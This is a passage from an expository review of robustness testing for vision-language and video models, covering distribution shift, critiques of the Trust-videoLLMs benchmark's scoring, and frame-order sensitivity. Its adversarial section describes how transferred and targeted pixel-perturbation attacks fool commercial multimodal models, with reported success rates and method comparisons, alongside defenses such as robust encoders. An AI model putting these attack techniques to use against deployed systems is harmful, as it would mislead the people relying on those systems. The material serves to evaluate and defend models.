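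The relation did not hold for recognizing tumors in slides of breast tissue, where the test slides came from a hospital that had contributed nothing to training. Models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new one. Miller and colleagues attribute most of the shift to differences in how hospitals stain and scan tissue. Strong data augmentation, meaning training on altered copies of the images, reduced the spread but did not remove it. Pretraining on ImageNet did not make accuracy at the familiar hospitals a better predictor of accuracy at the new one. The relation also failed for small photographs with added Gaussian noise.

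Accuracy on this year's satellite images is therefore a good guide to accuracy on next year's, but accuracy at familiar hospitals is a very poor guide to accuracy at a new one. Accuracy on familiar data can even be negatively correlated with accuracy on shifted data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can happen when training data is noisy and contains nuisance features, which carry no information about the right answer. Roughly, a model can fit the noise by relying on these features, which does little harm while they vary as they did in training but causes errors once they shift. The paper proves a lower bound on the error on shifted data for a linear classifier. Large vision-language models are far from linear, so the result shows that the correlation can be negative, but not how often it is.

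### A theory for vision-language models

Oh and colleagues tested whether larger shifts lead to worse answers in four models of the LLaVA family, an early line of open vision-language models. The familiar data were English questions about ordinary photographs. The researchers created 34 synthetic shifts by combining blur or frost on the images with typing errors or replaced words in the questions. They also used 27 natural shifts, which combined more varied photographs, grouped by their distance from the familiar ones, with translations of the questions into six languages. GPT-4 compared each answer with a reference answer, and a model's win rate is the share of these comparisons it won.

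Win rates fell as the shift grew, and fell furthest when image and question shifted together. It is less clear how much of this is due to unfamiliarity, because the more distant photographs may also come with harder questions, and a question in Greek also tests how well the language model knows Greek. Oh and colleagues also attribute the failures that others have reported in medicine and chemistry to distribution shift. That is plausible, but a chemistry question can be difficult even for a model trained on plenty of chemistry.

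To make scores comparable between domains, they use mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much one learns about the input from seeing the answer. It depends on the domain as well as on the model, since medical answers draw on a narrower vocabulary than answers about everyday scenes. They therefore subtract the value for the reference answers and call the result effective mutual information:

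$$\text{EMI} = I(\text{input};\ \text{model's answer}) - I(\text{input};\ \text{reference answer})$$

Suppose a model's mutual information is 2.0 on everyday images and 1.0 on medical ones, while the reference answers have 2.5 and 1.2. The EMI is then −0.5 on everyday images and −0.2 on medical ones, so by this measure the model does slightly better on the medical images, even though its mutual information there is half as high.

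The main theorem limits how far EMI can fall between familiar data $P$ and shifted data $Q$. In its simpler form, it assumes that the relation between images and questions, and between both and the answer, stays the same. Then

$$\text{EMI}_P - \text{EMI}_Q \le \hat{H}\left(\sqrt{D_{JS}(P_{X_v}\|Q_{X_v})} + \sqrt{D_{JS}(P_{X_t}\|Q_{X_t})}\right) + 8\Delta^{1/4}$$

Here $\hat{H}$ depends on how varied the answers to a single input can be, and $\Delta$ on how far the model's answers as a whole differ from the reference answers. The visual shift and the text shift each add a separate term, which matches the larger losses under joint shift. A more general version adds terms for changes in the relations.

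The bound is loose as a guarantee. Even if $\Delta$ is only 0.01, the last term is about 2.5, more than the whole mutual information in the example above. The bound works better for ranking shifts. Across the four models, the estimated bound and the estimated loss of EMI correlated at 0.75 for synthetic shifts and 0.57 for natural ones. EMI itself had rank correlations with the win rate of 0.65 to 0.79 on synthetic shifts and 0.46 to 0.72 on natural ones, and it can be computed without a language model as a judge.

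EMI measures only whether answers depend on the input. A model that called every cat a dog and every dog a cat would have the same mutual information as one that named them correctly. The theoretical link to the win rate holds only for a model whose answers are already close to the reference answers, which excludes such cases. Oh and colleagues also do not test shifts that break a misleading association from training, such as the one between cows and grass.

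### The aerial videos in Trust-videoLLMs

Wang and colleagues took the unfamiliar footage in their OOD component from CapEra, a dataset of aerial videos showing 25 kinds of event, including floods, fires and traffic accidents. They used 250 clips, each with five reference captions. The model being tested writes a caption for each clip, and DeepSeek, a language model, checks whether it matches the reference. Four automatic measures (BLEU, METEOR, CIDEr and ROUGE-L) compare its wording with that of the references. The caption score is the unweighted average of DeepSeek's result and the four measures.

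| Model | Captions judged to match | ROUGE-L | Caption score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 85.5% | 6.9 | 21.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 85.0% | 16.6 | 27.9 |
| GPT-4o | 71.0% | 13.3 | 24.8 |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 61.5% | 13.6 | 19.0 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 59.5% | 21.3 | 24.7 |
| LLaVA-Video-72B | 59.0% | 23.3 | 26.1 |

Four of the five scores are higher when a caption's wording is similar to the reference, so a model can lose a lot by phrasing a correct caption differently. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the most captions judged to match but ranked below LLaVA-Video-7B, whose match rate was 26 points lower. LLaVA-Video-72B ranked first in the OOD component but only eighth by judged matches among the 19 models in the printed table.

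The results also don't establish that aerial footage is a problem for these models. Wang and colleagues chose it because captioning datasets usually contain little of it, but they could not check the training data of the commercial models. Their benchmark also has a captioning task with ordinary videos, and 18 models have published scores on both tasks. The judge's scores were higher on the aerial videos for 17 of the 18 models, while ROUGE-L was lower for all of them. GPT-4o's judge score was 44.4% on the ordinary videos and 71.0% on the aerial ones, while its ROUGE-L fell from 27.0 to 13.3. The two tasks differ in their videos, their reference captions and possibly the judge's instructions, so neither change measures the effect of the shift. Measuring it would require ground-level videos of similar events, with captions in the same style.

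The stated formula defines the OOD score as half the difference between this caption score and the noise drop, so it mixes an absolute score on unfamiliar footage with a loss relative to clean video. A model with good captions and a large noise drop could therefore get the same middling score as one with poor captions and a small drop.

The printed totals mostly come to half the caption score instead, as if noise hardly counted. Five models have both a caption score and a noise drop in print, which allows a comparison with the formula:

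| Model | Caption score | Noise drop | Printed total | Total by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-72B | 26.1 | 14.5 | 13.0 | 5.8 |
| GPT-4o | 24.8 | 26.2 | 11.6 | −0.7 |
| Oryx1.5-7B | 19.6 | 1.0 | 9.8 | 9.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 41.9 | 9.5 | −13.5 |
| ShareGPT4Video-8B | 18.6 | −2.5 | 9.4 | 10.6 |

Correcting the arithmetic would move ShareGPT4Video from last of the five to first, but it would not make the score much more useful. The published noise drops span about 44 points and the caption scores about 22, so the corrected ranking would mostly reflect noise rather than captioning. Across the 23 models, the OOD ranking has almost no correlation with the ranking by overall trustworthiness, but with a score built this way, that is weak evidence about either kind of robustness. Separate rankings for judged captions and noise would be easier to interpret.

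## Adversarial perturbation

An adversarial perturbation is the change to an image, within a fixed size limit, that most damages a model's answer. Adversarial tests therefore measure how a model performs in the worst case, whereas corruption tests measure how it performs under typical conditions, where noise and unfamiliar footage do harm only by accident.

### The definition and the bound

Let $x$ be an image, $p$ a question and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ the tokens of the correct answer. The loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ is

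$$\mathcal{L}(\theta; x, p, y) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, p)$$

It is small when the model gives the correct answer a high probability. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, write the perturbation as

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(\theta; x + \delta, p, y)$$

The condition under the maximum means that no value in the image may change by more than $\varepsilon$. Digital images usually store the red, green and blue of each pixel as numbers from 0 to 255. A bound of 16/255 lets each number rise or fall by up to 16, about 6% of the full range. Tests of defenses often use 4/255 or 8/255, which make the changes harder to see.

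Such small changes can have a large effect because there are so many of them. An RGB image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose a feature inside the model is a weighted sum of these values, with weights of equal size. If every value moves 16 steps up or down at random, most of the changes cancel. Moving each value by the same amount in the direction that raises the feature produces a total change about 388 times (the square root of 150,528) the typical random one. Real encoders are not linear, but this is roughly why a model can cope with heavy random noise and still fail on a much fainter adversarial pattern.

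In practice nobody can find the true maximum for a large model. An attack finds some harmful perturbation within the bound, and there may be worse ones. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, and a better attack can show that the real figure is lower.

### Types of attack

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. A targeted attack has to produce a particular wrong answer, such as describing a photograph of a dog as a street market. This is much harder, so a targeted success rate of 30% may reflect a stronger attack than an untargeted rate of 50%.

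Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute its gradients, which measure how the loss changes with each pixel. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's answers. Outsiders have only black-box access to commercial models, so most attacks on them are transferred. The attacker computes the perturbation on open models, called surrogates, and then gives the perturbed image to the commercial model.

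In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) achieved targeted attack success rates of up to 93% on GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 without querying the models first. A version of the attack that used a limited number of queries reached up to 97%. The altered images kept a peak signal-to-noise ratio above 30 decibels, which corresponds to a root-mean-square change in pixel values of less than about 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

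### Why perturbations transfer

A perturbation computed for one network can also fool another. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) attributes this to patterns in the training data that predict the right answer well but that tiny changes to the input can reverse. For example, fine texture might identify a dog as reliably as the shape of its head, though a person would go by the shape. Different models trained on similar data tend to learn the same brittle patterns, so a perturbation that fools one model by reversing them can fool others too.

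Adversarial perturbations often transfer between models, but not always. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) constructs a task on which perturbations do not transfer between linear and quadratic models. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) considers two networks that compute the same function but represent it differently. A change to the input has the same effect on both networks, but a change computed for the internal features of one is very unlikely to work when added to the features of the other, because the same feature values represent different things in each network.

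Attackers can often avoid this obstacle with vision-language models because the models share an image encoder. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust CLIP* that LLaVA and OpenFlamingo have different language models but use the same frozen CLIP encoder. If a perturbation gives an image of a dog the CLIP features of a street market, both language models receive those features. According to *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026), most large vision-language models use CLIP as their encoder.

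Even separately trained encoders can be similar enough for an attack built on one to transfer to another. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, compared encoders by whether they represent the same pairs of images as similar. By this measure, a CLIP encoder and the encoder of InternVL-3.5 were more alike in some late layers than in the last one, which earlier attacks had relied on. An attack that used several late layers had an average success rate of 77.1% on 10 frontier models, compared with 36.2% for M-Attack, a 2025 method, using the same surrogates. The new attack also differed from M-Attack in other ways, so the extra layers may not explain the whole gain.

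### The tests in Trust-videoLLMs

Wang and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on classification and captioning, using 100 MVBench clips for each task. They perturbed only selected key frames, with a bound of 16/255. Their method, MI-CWA, comes from research on transfer attacks, which were the only option against the commercial models.

In classification, GPT-4o fell from 69% to 64% and Claude 4 Sonnet rose from 52% to 54%. Four open models have printed results for both tasks:

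| Model | Classification, clean | Classification, attacked | Captions judged correct, clean | Captions judged correct, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT4Video-8B | 41% | 33% | 43% | 24% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 61% | 53.3% | 66% | 49% |
| mPLUG-Owl3-7B | 58% | 51% | 66% | 67% |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 69% | 64% | 66% | 66% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that models that did better under attack, such as Claude 4 Sonnet, may have been trained on attacked images (adversarial training). But Claude 4 Sonnet gained only two answers in 100, which is too small a gain to need a special explanation.

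Sampling error could account for most of the classification ranking. Across the 16 models in the printed table, accuracy fell by an average of 2.9 points, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points. If the attack changed 10% of each model's answers, each drop would have a standard error of about 3.1 points, and chance would account for about 86% of the variance between models. If it changed 5%, chance would account for about 43%.

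If all 16 models had the same true drop of 2.9 points, with a tenth of answers changing and independent errors, the smallest observed drop should be around −2.6 and the largest around 8.5. These are close to the actual extremes of −3 and 8. Because every model saw the same videos, their errors are probably correlated, which would reduce the spread due to chance. Even so, the table gives little reason to call one model more robust than another. The attack does seem to have had some effect overall, since 11 models lost accuracy and only three gained.

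The ranking uses an average of four measures, which favors models whose scores start too low to fall much. The average also counts the same loss twice, because accuracy and recall are identical in every row.

The largest caption results are more reliable. ShareGPT4Video's 19-point loss would be nearly four times its standard error even if 30% of the judgments had changed. Captions also seem to contribute the most to the combined adversarial score. For ShareGPT4Video, the average of the 8-point classification loss and the 19-point caption loss is 13.5, which matches the printed total. The same calculation fits LLaVA-Video and mPLUG-Owl3 but is half a point off for VideoLLaMA3.

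MiniCPM-V-2.6 ranks first of the 23 models in this component, with a score of −4.5. Its classification results hardly changed, so its captions must have improved by about nine points under attack. There is no obvious reason why a perturbation designed to harm performance would improve captions, so random variation in the captions or in the judge's decisions seems a more likely explanation than unusual robustness.

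A large loss under a transferred attack is good evidence of weakness, but a small loss shows only that these particular perturbations, computed on other models, did little harm. This is useful if the danger is an image manipulated without a particular model in mind, but it is very weak evidence about the worst case. In a white-box test by Schlarmann and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 fell from 74.5% to 0.0% on VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, with a perturbation bound of only 4/255. The Trust-videoLLMs attack used a bound four times as large and usually lowered a model's score by a few points. The models and tasks differ, but the attacker's lack of gradients and the clean frames probably explain much of the difference.

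### Stronger attacks on commercial models

The strength of the attack can matter more than the choice of model. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, ran several targeted attacks on the same commercial models, using the same 1,000 image pairs. Each attack tried to make the model describe one image in a pair as if it were the other. The model wrote a short caption for each image, and the attack counted as successful if GPT-4o rated the similarity of the two captions at 0.5 or higher.

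These are the success rates of the three strongest attacks, all with a bound of 16/255:

| Model | M-Attack-v2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 45.4% | 45.3% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.5% | 67.3% | 77.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 71.3% | 81.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.3% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 68.3% | 75.6% |

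COA, another attack with the same bound, succeeded in an average of only 0.1% of cases on six commercial models, while IAU-FOA averaged 75.0%. A tester using only COA would have concluded that these models were almost perfectly robust. COA's near-zero success rate also shows that GPT-4o, which did the scoring, rarely counted unrelated captions as a match.

The ranking of models also depends on the attack. Gemini 3.7 Flash resisted M-Attack-v2 better than Claude Opus 5 by 11.6 points, but did worse against the other two attacks. With 1,000 pairs, that gap is far beyond sampling error. A ranking based on one transferred attack partly reflects how well that attack suits each model.

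Some models seem harder to fool than others. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest attack success rate in all three columns, and *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) found the GPT-5 series more resistant to transferred attacks than GPT-4.1. Very low success rates are harder to interpret. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), targeted attacks succeeded more than 45% of the time on Granite-Vision-3.2-2B at the larger bounds, but only about 2% of the time on Phi-3.5-Vision at every bound. A larger bound gives an attacker strictly more options, so a success rate that does not rise with the bound may mean that the attack was unsuited to the model rather than that the model was robust.

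Attacks have improved quickly. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) reached 26% targeted success on Claude 3.5, compared with 7% for M-Attack. In *Beyond Random Starts*, Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026) raised the success rate of an already strong attack by 4.4 points on GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. On open models, a version of their method that needed about a hundredth of the computation outperformed MPCAttack. Nie and colleagues found that raising the target model's reasoning effort sometimes made their attack more effective, perhaps because the model reasons from features that are already wrong.

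### Robust encoders and their cost

One defense against attacks on the image encoder is to replace it with an encoder trained to resist them. An early method, TeCoA, trained CLIP to classify attacked ImageNet pictures correctly. This training distorted CLIP's features for other uses, and models that used the retrained encoder gave noticeably worse answers on clean images.

Schlarmann and colleagues instead trained the encoder to keep its original features. Their method, FARE, minimizes

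$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \left\| \phi(x + \delta) - \phi_0(x) \right\|^2$$

where $\phi_0$ is the original encoder, $\phi$ the new one and $\delta$ a perturbation of the clean image $x$. The features of the worst perturbed image should be close to those that the original encoder gave the clean image. The maximum includes the case of no perturbation, so the features of the clean image also stay close to the originals, and developers can put the new encoder into an existing model without retraining the rest. The training took about 0.2% of the computation that CLIP itself had needed.

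Robustness still cost clean accuracy. For LLaVA-1.5 the results were:

| Encoder | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, attacked at 4/255 | TextVQA, clean | TextVQA, attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.5% | 0.0% | 37.1% | 0.0% |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 71.7% | 23.0% | 31.9% | 9.1% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 68.3% | 30.5% | 27.6% | 10.9% |

The stronger version of FARE lost about a quarter of its clean accuracy on TextVQA, which contains questions about text in images, but only a twelfth on VQAv2. Reading depends on fine detail, and an encoder that learns to ignore small pixel changes may lose some of that detail.

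Malik and colleagues argue that staying close to CLIP's original features limits how robust an encoder can become. They trained LLaVA to use encoders that other researchers had trained from scratch on attacked images and captions from the web. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of visual questions, with perturbations of up to 8/255. The stronger attack tries several correct answers as starting points and is repeated on images where earlier attempts failed.

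| Encoder in LLaVA | Clean | Weaker attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 54.6% | 12.5% | 0% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 48.5% | 25.9% | 14.2% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 51.9% | 32.5% | 25.9% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, with further adversarial training of LLaVA | 49.4% | 34.0% | 30.2% |

The newer encoder outperforms FARE in every column, including on clean images. But even the best defended version answers fewer than a third of the questions correctly under the stronger attack. FARE's score nearly halves from the weaker attack to the stronger one, another case where a weak test makes a model look more robust than it is.

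Malik and colleagues credit the gain to training on images together with text, because an encoder with adversarial training on ImageNet alone did badly. That encoder was also smaller and had far less training data, so the comparison doesn't show which of these differences caused the poor result. They have better evidence that adversarial training of LLaVA helped only when the encoder was already robust. With the ordinary CLIP encoder, this training lowered clean accuracy from 54.5% to 36.5%, and accuracy under the stronger attack stayed at zero.

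Other recent methods try to avoid the loss of clean accuracy. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) proposes R-Adapt, which needs much less data than ordinary adversarial training and better balances clean and attacked performance. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) reports 66.0% clean and 58.4% attacked accuracy on ImageNet for its own method, against 48.8% and 14.0% for FARE. The improvement is very large, but it is for classifying images into known categories, which is easier to defend than free description. The result would be more convincing if it held up against attacks designed for this defense.

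### Cleaning the image instead

A defense that takes less compute is to alter the image before the model receives it, in the hope of destroying the perturbation. Jia and colleagues tried six such defenses against their attack on commercial models. JPEG compression lowered the average success rate from 85.5% to 80.3%, and a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighborhood, lowered it to 60.5%. The best defense, a learned method called DISCO, lowered it only to 58.7%. These figures come from 100 image pairs per model, fewer than in the main test.

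Malik and colleagues found that adding random noise to images raised the performance of LLaVA with its ordinary encoder under attack from near zero to about the level of models with robust encoders, with little loss on clean images. The encoder's features seem to be stable around clean images but fragile around attacked ones, so noise tends to push the features of attacked images back toward the originals. The defense held against an attack that averaged over many noisy copies of the image, but not against attackers with full knowledge of the system. Warnings in the prompt that the image might be manipulated had helped against a weaker attack in earlier work, but against the stronger attack they made almost no difference to models without a robust encoder.

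### What robust encoders leave unprotected

A robust encoder protects mainly against perturbations like those it was trained on. In Malik and colleagues' tests, FARE encoders trained at 4/255 partly resisted targeted attacks at that bound, but attacks at 8/255 again mostly succeeded. The attacks on commercial models in the table above used 16/255.

Robustness to computed perturbations does not carry over to difficult ordinary images either. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary CLIP models with robust versions, including FARE, on images without such perturbations. One set, ImageNet-A, contains natural photographs that people usually recognize but an older classifier got wrong. Another shows objects with misleading labels attached, such as the word "dog" on a cat. The robust models averaged 34.2% on the first and 31.6% on the second, below ordinary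 CLIP on both. Using a robust encoder may therefore make a model harder to attack with computed perturbations but easier to confuse with a misleading label.

CLIP's text encoder is also vulnerable to attack. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) introduced LEAF, an adversarial training method for the text encoder that improved accuracy on attacked text while keeping the benefits of a robust image encoder. LEAF matters most for image search and image generation, which use CLIP's text features directly. Models like LLaVA pass the question directly to the language model, so neither encoder defense protects them from a misleading question.

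## Temporal robustness and sensitivity to the order of frames

Temporal robustness is how stable a model's answers are when video frames are missing or out of order. Rearranging the frames can change the right answer, however, so stability is not always desirable.

### When an answer should change

Take a clip of a red door opening. Played backwards, it shows a red door closing. Whether a model's answer ought to change depends on both the question and the disturbance:

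| Change to the clip | "What color is the door?" | "Is the door opening or closing?" |
|---|---|---|
| A few frames missing | Red | Opening, if the remaining frames still show the movement |
| Frames reversed | Red | Closing |
| Frames thoroughly shuffled | Red | Usually impossible to tell |

A model that answers "opening" for both the normal and the reversed clip is stable, but its answer for the reversed clip is wrong. If the tester carelessly leaves "opening" in the answer key after reversing the clip, this model gets full marks both times and shows no drop in accuracy, while a model that correctly answers "closing" loses the point.

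A small drop can therefore mean either that a model worked out what happened despite the gaps or that it never used the order of the frames. Removing frames tests whether a model can cope with gaps only if the question depends on order and the remaining frames contain enough evidence. Reversing the video tests whether the model uses order, provided that the correct answer changes with it. Giving credit only when a model is right about both versions is stricter, because a model that answers "opening" both times then scores zero.

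### The temporal test in Trust-videoLLMs

Wang and colleagues took 200 clips from MVBench and dropped or shuffled frames with a probability of 0.2. They scored each model by how much accuracy it lost on the multiple-choice questions. The probability may apply to single frames or to whole clips. If it applies to whole clips, about 160 of the 200 were unchanged, and the loss of accuracy on the altered clips was about five times the reported figure.

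The drops range from −3.8 points (a gain) for Oryx-34B, which ranks first, to 4.2 for MiniCPM-o-2.6, which ranks last, and average 1.2 points. The written discussion does not always match the table. It describes Oryx-34B as struggling and gives the Gemini 1.5 series a drop of 0.0%, but the table lists −2.8 for Pro and 0.6 for Flash.

The differences between models are about as large as chance would produce. The 23 drops have a standard deviation of 2.2 points, which matches the standard error calculated earlier for a single drop when a tenth of the answers change. With independent errors of that size, 23 equally robust models would typically span about 8.6 points from best to worst, and the actual span is 8.0. If only a twentieth of the answers change, chance still accounts for about half of the variance.

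Even so, models that understand video better clearly tend to rank lower in temporal robustness. Perceptual truthfulness, one of the benchmark's two truthfulness components, combines reasoning about a video's content, questions about time and motion, and video description. Qwen2.5-VL-7B ranks first in perceptual truthfulness but 21st in temporal robustness. Oryx-34B ranks 20th in perceptual truthfulness and first in temporal robustness, and Video-ChatGPT-7B ranks last and fifth, respectively.

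The rank correlation between the two components, recomputed here from the ranks in Wang and colleagues' table, is about −0.70:

$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 3446}{23 \times 528} \approx -0.70$$

where $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks and $n$ the number of models. The table puts two models in ninth place for truthfulness, and the calculation moves MiniCPM-V-2.6 to tenth because its score is lower. There is also a mismatch in the temporal ranks, where LLaVA-Video-72B is 14th with a drop that should place it 21st. Correcting this changes the result only to −0.71.

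The longer version of the paper mentions significant negative correlations between temporal robustness and truthfulness. It still calls temporal robustness a pivotal factor in how well models do, although its correlation with overall rank is only 0.31.

The other truthfulness component, which covers event sequences and hallucination, gives a similar figure of −0.68, but its totals are doubtful. For example, Video-ChatGPT reportedly scored 90.7% on event sequences and 19.8% on hallucination. The stated formula averages the two scores, which gives 55.3, but the printed total is 12.9.

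A correlation of −0.70 would be unlikely if the scores were mostly noise. For two unrelated rankings of 23 models, the correlation would be more than about 0.41 from zero only one time in twenty. If half of the variance in the drops were independent noise, even a perfect underlying relation would produce a correlation of only about −0.71. Either the disturbance changed fewer answers than assumed above, or the errors are not independent. The models answered questions about the same clips, and strong models tend to get the same questions right, so an unlucky choice of frames to drop could have made many of them miss the same questions.

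### Why better models might lose more

Weaker models may treat a video as an unordered set of frames, which would explain the pattern. Shuffling the frames would then hurt only the models that follow the order of events. Results on the benchmark's questions about time offer some support for this. Among the nine models with a reported accuracy on these questions, higher accuracy goes with a larger drop on the disturbed clips (rank correlation 0.75). LiveCC-7B scored 68.3% and lost 3.0 points, whereas Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 50.0% and gained 2.8. But models that are good at questions about time are often good at other questions too, so the correlation may reflect general ability rather than the use of order.

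A floor effect would produce the same pattern. Video-ChatGPT scored 1.3% on the questions about time. If it scored about as low here, it had only two or three correct answers to begin with, so its drop of 0.2 points doesn't show whether it uses the order of frames.

A floor effect does not explain every case. Gemini 1.5 Pro ranks third in temporal robustness, but its score had plenty of room to fall. *Lost in Time* (Cores, Dorkenwald and colleagues, 2024) tested it separately and reported 60.5% on the whole of MVBench.

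A third possible explanation is that most of the questions do not depend on frame order. This would explain why the drops are small for every model, but not why the more truthful models had larger drops. It could also be true alongside the other two explanations. The three would be much easier to distinguish if every model's clean accuracy were published, with separate drops for questions that need order and questions that don't.

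### What TVBench showed about MVBench

*MVBench* (2023) describes its 20 tasks as ones that cannot be solved effectively from a single frame. Cores and colleagues tested this by giving models one random frame, a shuffled video or a reversed video. GPT-4o scored 47.8% with one frame and 49.1% with the video, while guessing would give 27.3%. A single frame was therefore enough for nearly all of GPT-4o's improvement over guessing.

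Some questions could be answered without the video. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 38.2% from the text alone. In one counting task, the right answer was "3" for 90 of 200 questions, and some of the wrong options written by a language model were implausible. NextQA, another common benchmark, has similar problems. Tarsier-34B, an open video model, scored 79.0% on it with normal videos, 78.5% with the frames shuffled and 71.3% with a single frame.

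Cores and colleagues built TVBench to remove these shortcuts. It has 2,654 questions in ten tasks, with short template questions and wrong answers that fit the scene. When a question asks which of two actions came first, for example, both actions occur in the video. People score 94.8%. These are the 2024 results for four models, in percent:

| Model | MVBench, normal | MVBench, shuffled | MVBench, reversed | TVBench, normal | TVBench, shuffled | TVBench, reversed |
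|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarsier-34B | 67.6 | 61.2 | 67.7 | 55.5 | 38.0 | 27.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60.5 | 56.8 | 53.1 | 47.6 | 36.1 | 27.0 |
| PLLaVA-34B | 58.1 | 56.7 | 56.2 | 42.3 | 37.2 | 33.4 |
| ST-LLM | 54.9 | 53.9 | 53.4 | 35.7 | 35.0 | 34.7 |
| Guessing | 27.3 | 27.3 | 27.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |

On MVBench, shuffling the frames of every video lowered these models' scores by 1.0 to 6.4 points. Wang and colleagues disturbed only about a fifth of the frames or clips, so the average drop of 1.2 points they report is unsurprising. A test built on these questions can hardly produce a large drop when the frame order is disturbed, regardless of how the model uses that order.

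On TVBench, the models that lose the most accuracy when frames are shuffled tend to be the ones that do best on normal videos. ST-LLM lost 0.7 points and Tarsier-34B lost 17.5, but ST-LLM looks robust only because it was already close to guessing on normal videos. Across the eight models with both scores, accuracy on normal videos and the size of the drop have a rank correlation of 0.98, which is almost inevitable when shuffling pushes every model toward chance.

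The task on opposite actions comes closest to the example of the door. A model has to choose between an action and its opposite, and reversing the video generally turns one into the other. Cores and colleagues kept the original answers, so the last column below switches them, on the assumption that every reversed clip shows the opposite action and every reply picked one of the two options:

| Model | Normal | Shuffled | Reversed, original answers | Reversed, switched answers |
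|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarsier-34B | 84.4% | 55.6% | 19.1% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 77.8% | 51.9% | 26.9% | 73.1% |
| VideoChat2 | 48.1% | 48.1% | 45.6% | 54.4% |

Tarsier's fall from 84.4% to 19.1% is close to ideal behavior, because the model mostly described the action in the video it received. VideoChat2 was guessing throughout, and its score barely changed.

Scores on TVBench have risen since then. Han, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Arrow of Time*, list Gemini 2.5 Pro at 62.6%, still about 32 points below human performance. They use MVBench only as a control, to check that training on temporal order does not harm general video understanding. *What Happens When* (2025) similarly treats MVBench as a test of general video understanding and introduces a separate benchmark, VECTOR, for the order of events.

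### Telling forward from backward

Order also matters when the task is to tell whether a clip is running forward or backward. The clip has to show something that does not happen in reverse, such as snow falling off a roof. A clip of a door opening would not work, because played backward it looks like a door closing naturally.

In *Which Way Does Time Flow?*, Matta, Pereira and colleagues (2025) showed models 212 three-second clips from an earlier experiment with human viewers, playing each clip forward and backward. The clips show falling objects, explosions, people or vehicles moving forward, and hands dividing or assembling things. The benchmark leaves out back-and-forth motion, for which people judged the direction correctly only 61.1% of the time.

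| Model or group | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People | 89.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, low reasoning effort | 61.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.1% |
| GPT-5 | 56.1% |
| GPT-4o | 52.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 50.0% |

These models are all more than a year old, and current ones may do better. The choice of clips also raises the human score. In the full experiment, which included back-and-forth motion, people mistook 39% of reversed clips for forward ones.

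Many of the models gave stable but wrong answers, as in the door example. GPT-4o answered "forward" for 87% of the clips. Together with its accuracy, this implies that it was right on roughly 90% of the forward clips and 16% of the reversed ones. Qwen2-VL-7B recognized none of the reversed clips, and it would get a perfect score on a test that checked only whether its answer stayed the same.

More frames did not help GPT-4.1 much. It scored 60.1% at four frames per second and 60.6% at the full 30, so frame sampling was not what limited its accuracy. Worked examples in the prompt helped GPT-5 slightly and made GPT-4.1 worse. Gemini's accuracy fell from 61.1% to 58.7% as its reasoning effort rose, which Matta and colleagues see as a sign that reasoning strengthens the bias toward "forward". With 424 videos, each score has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the evidence that reasoning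 reduces accuracy is weak. A safer conclusion is that extra reasoning brought no clear benefit.

Ordinary fine-tuning failed too. Matta and colleagues trained two Qwen models on up to 5,000 labeled clips, half of them reversed. After training, the models answered "backward" more often, but their accuracy stayed between 49% and 52%.

### Where the order gets lost

Han and colleagues looked for where in the pipeline this information disappears. They froze several image and video encoders and trained a small classifier on the features of each to tell forward clips from backward ones. With V-JEPA, a family of encoders that process several frames together, the classifier reached up to 88.8% accuracy on the clips from Matta and colleagues, about the human level, but it stayed at chance with encoders that work mainly frame by frame.

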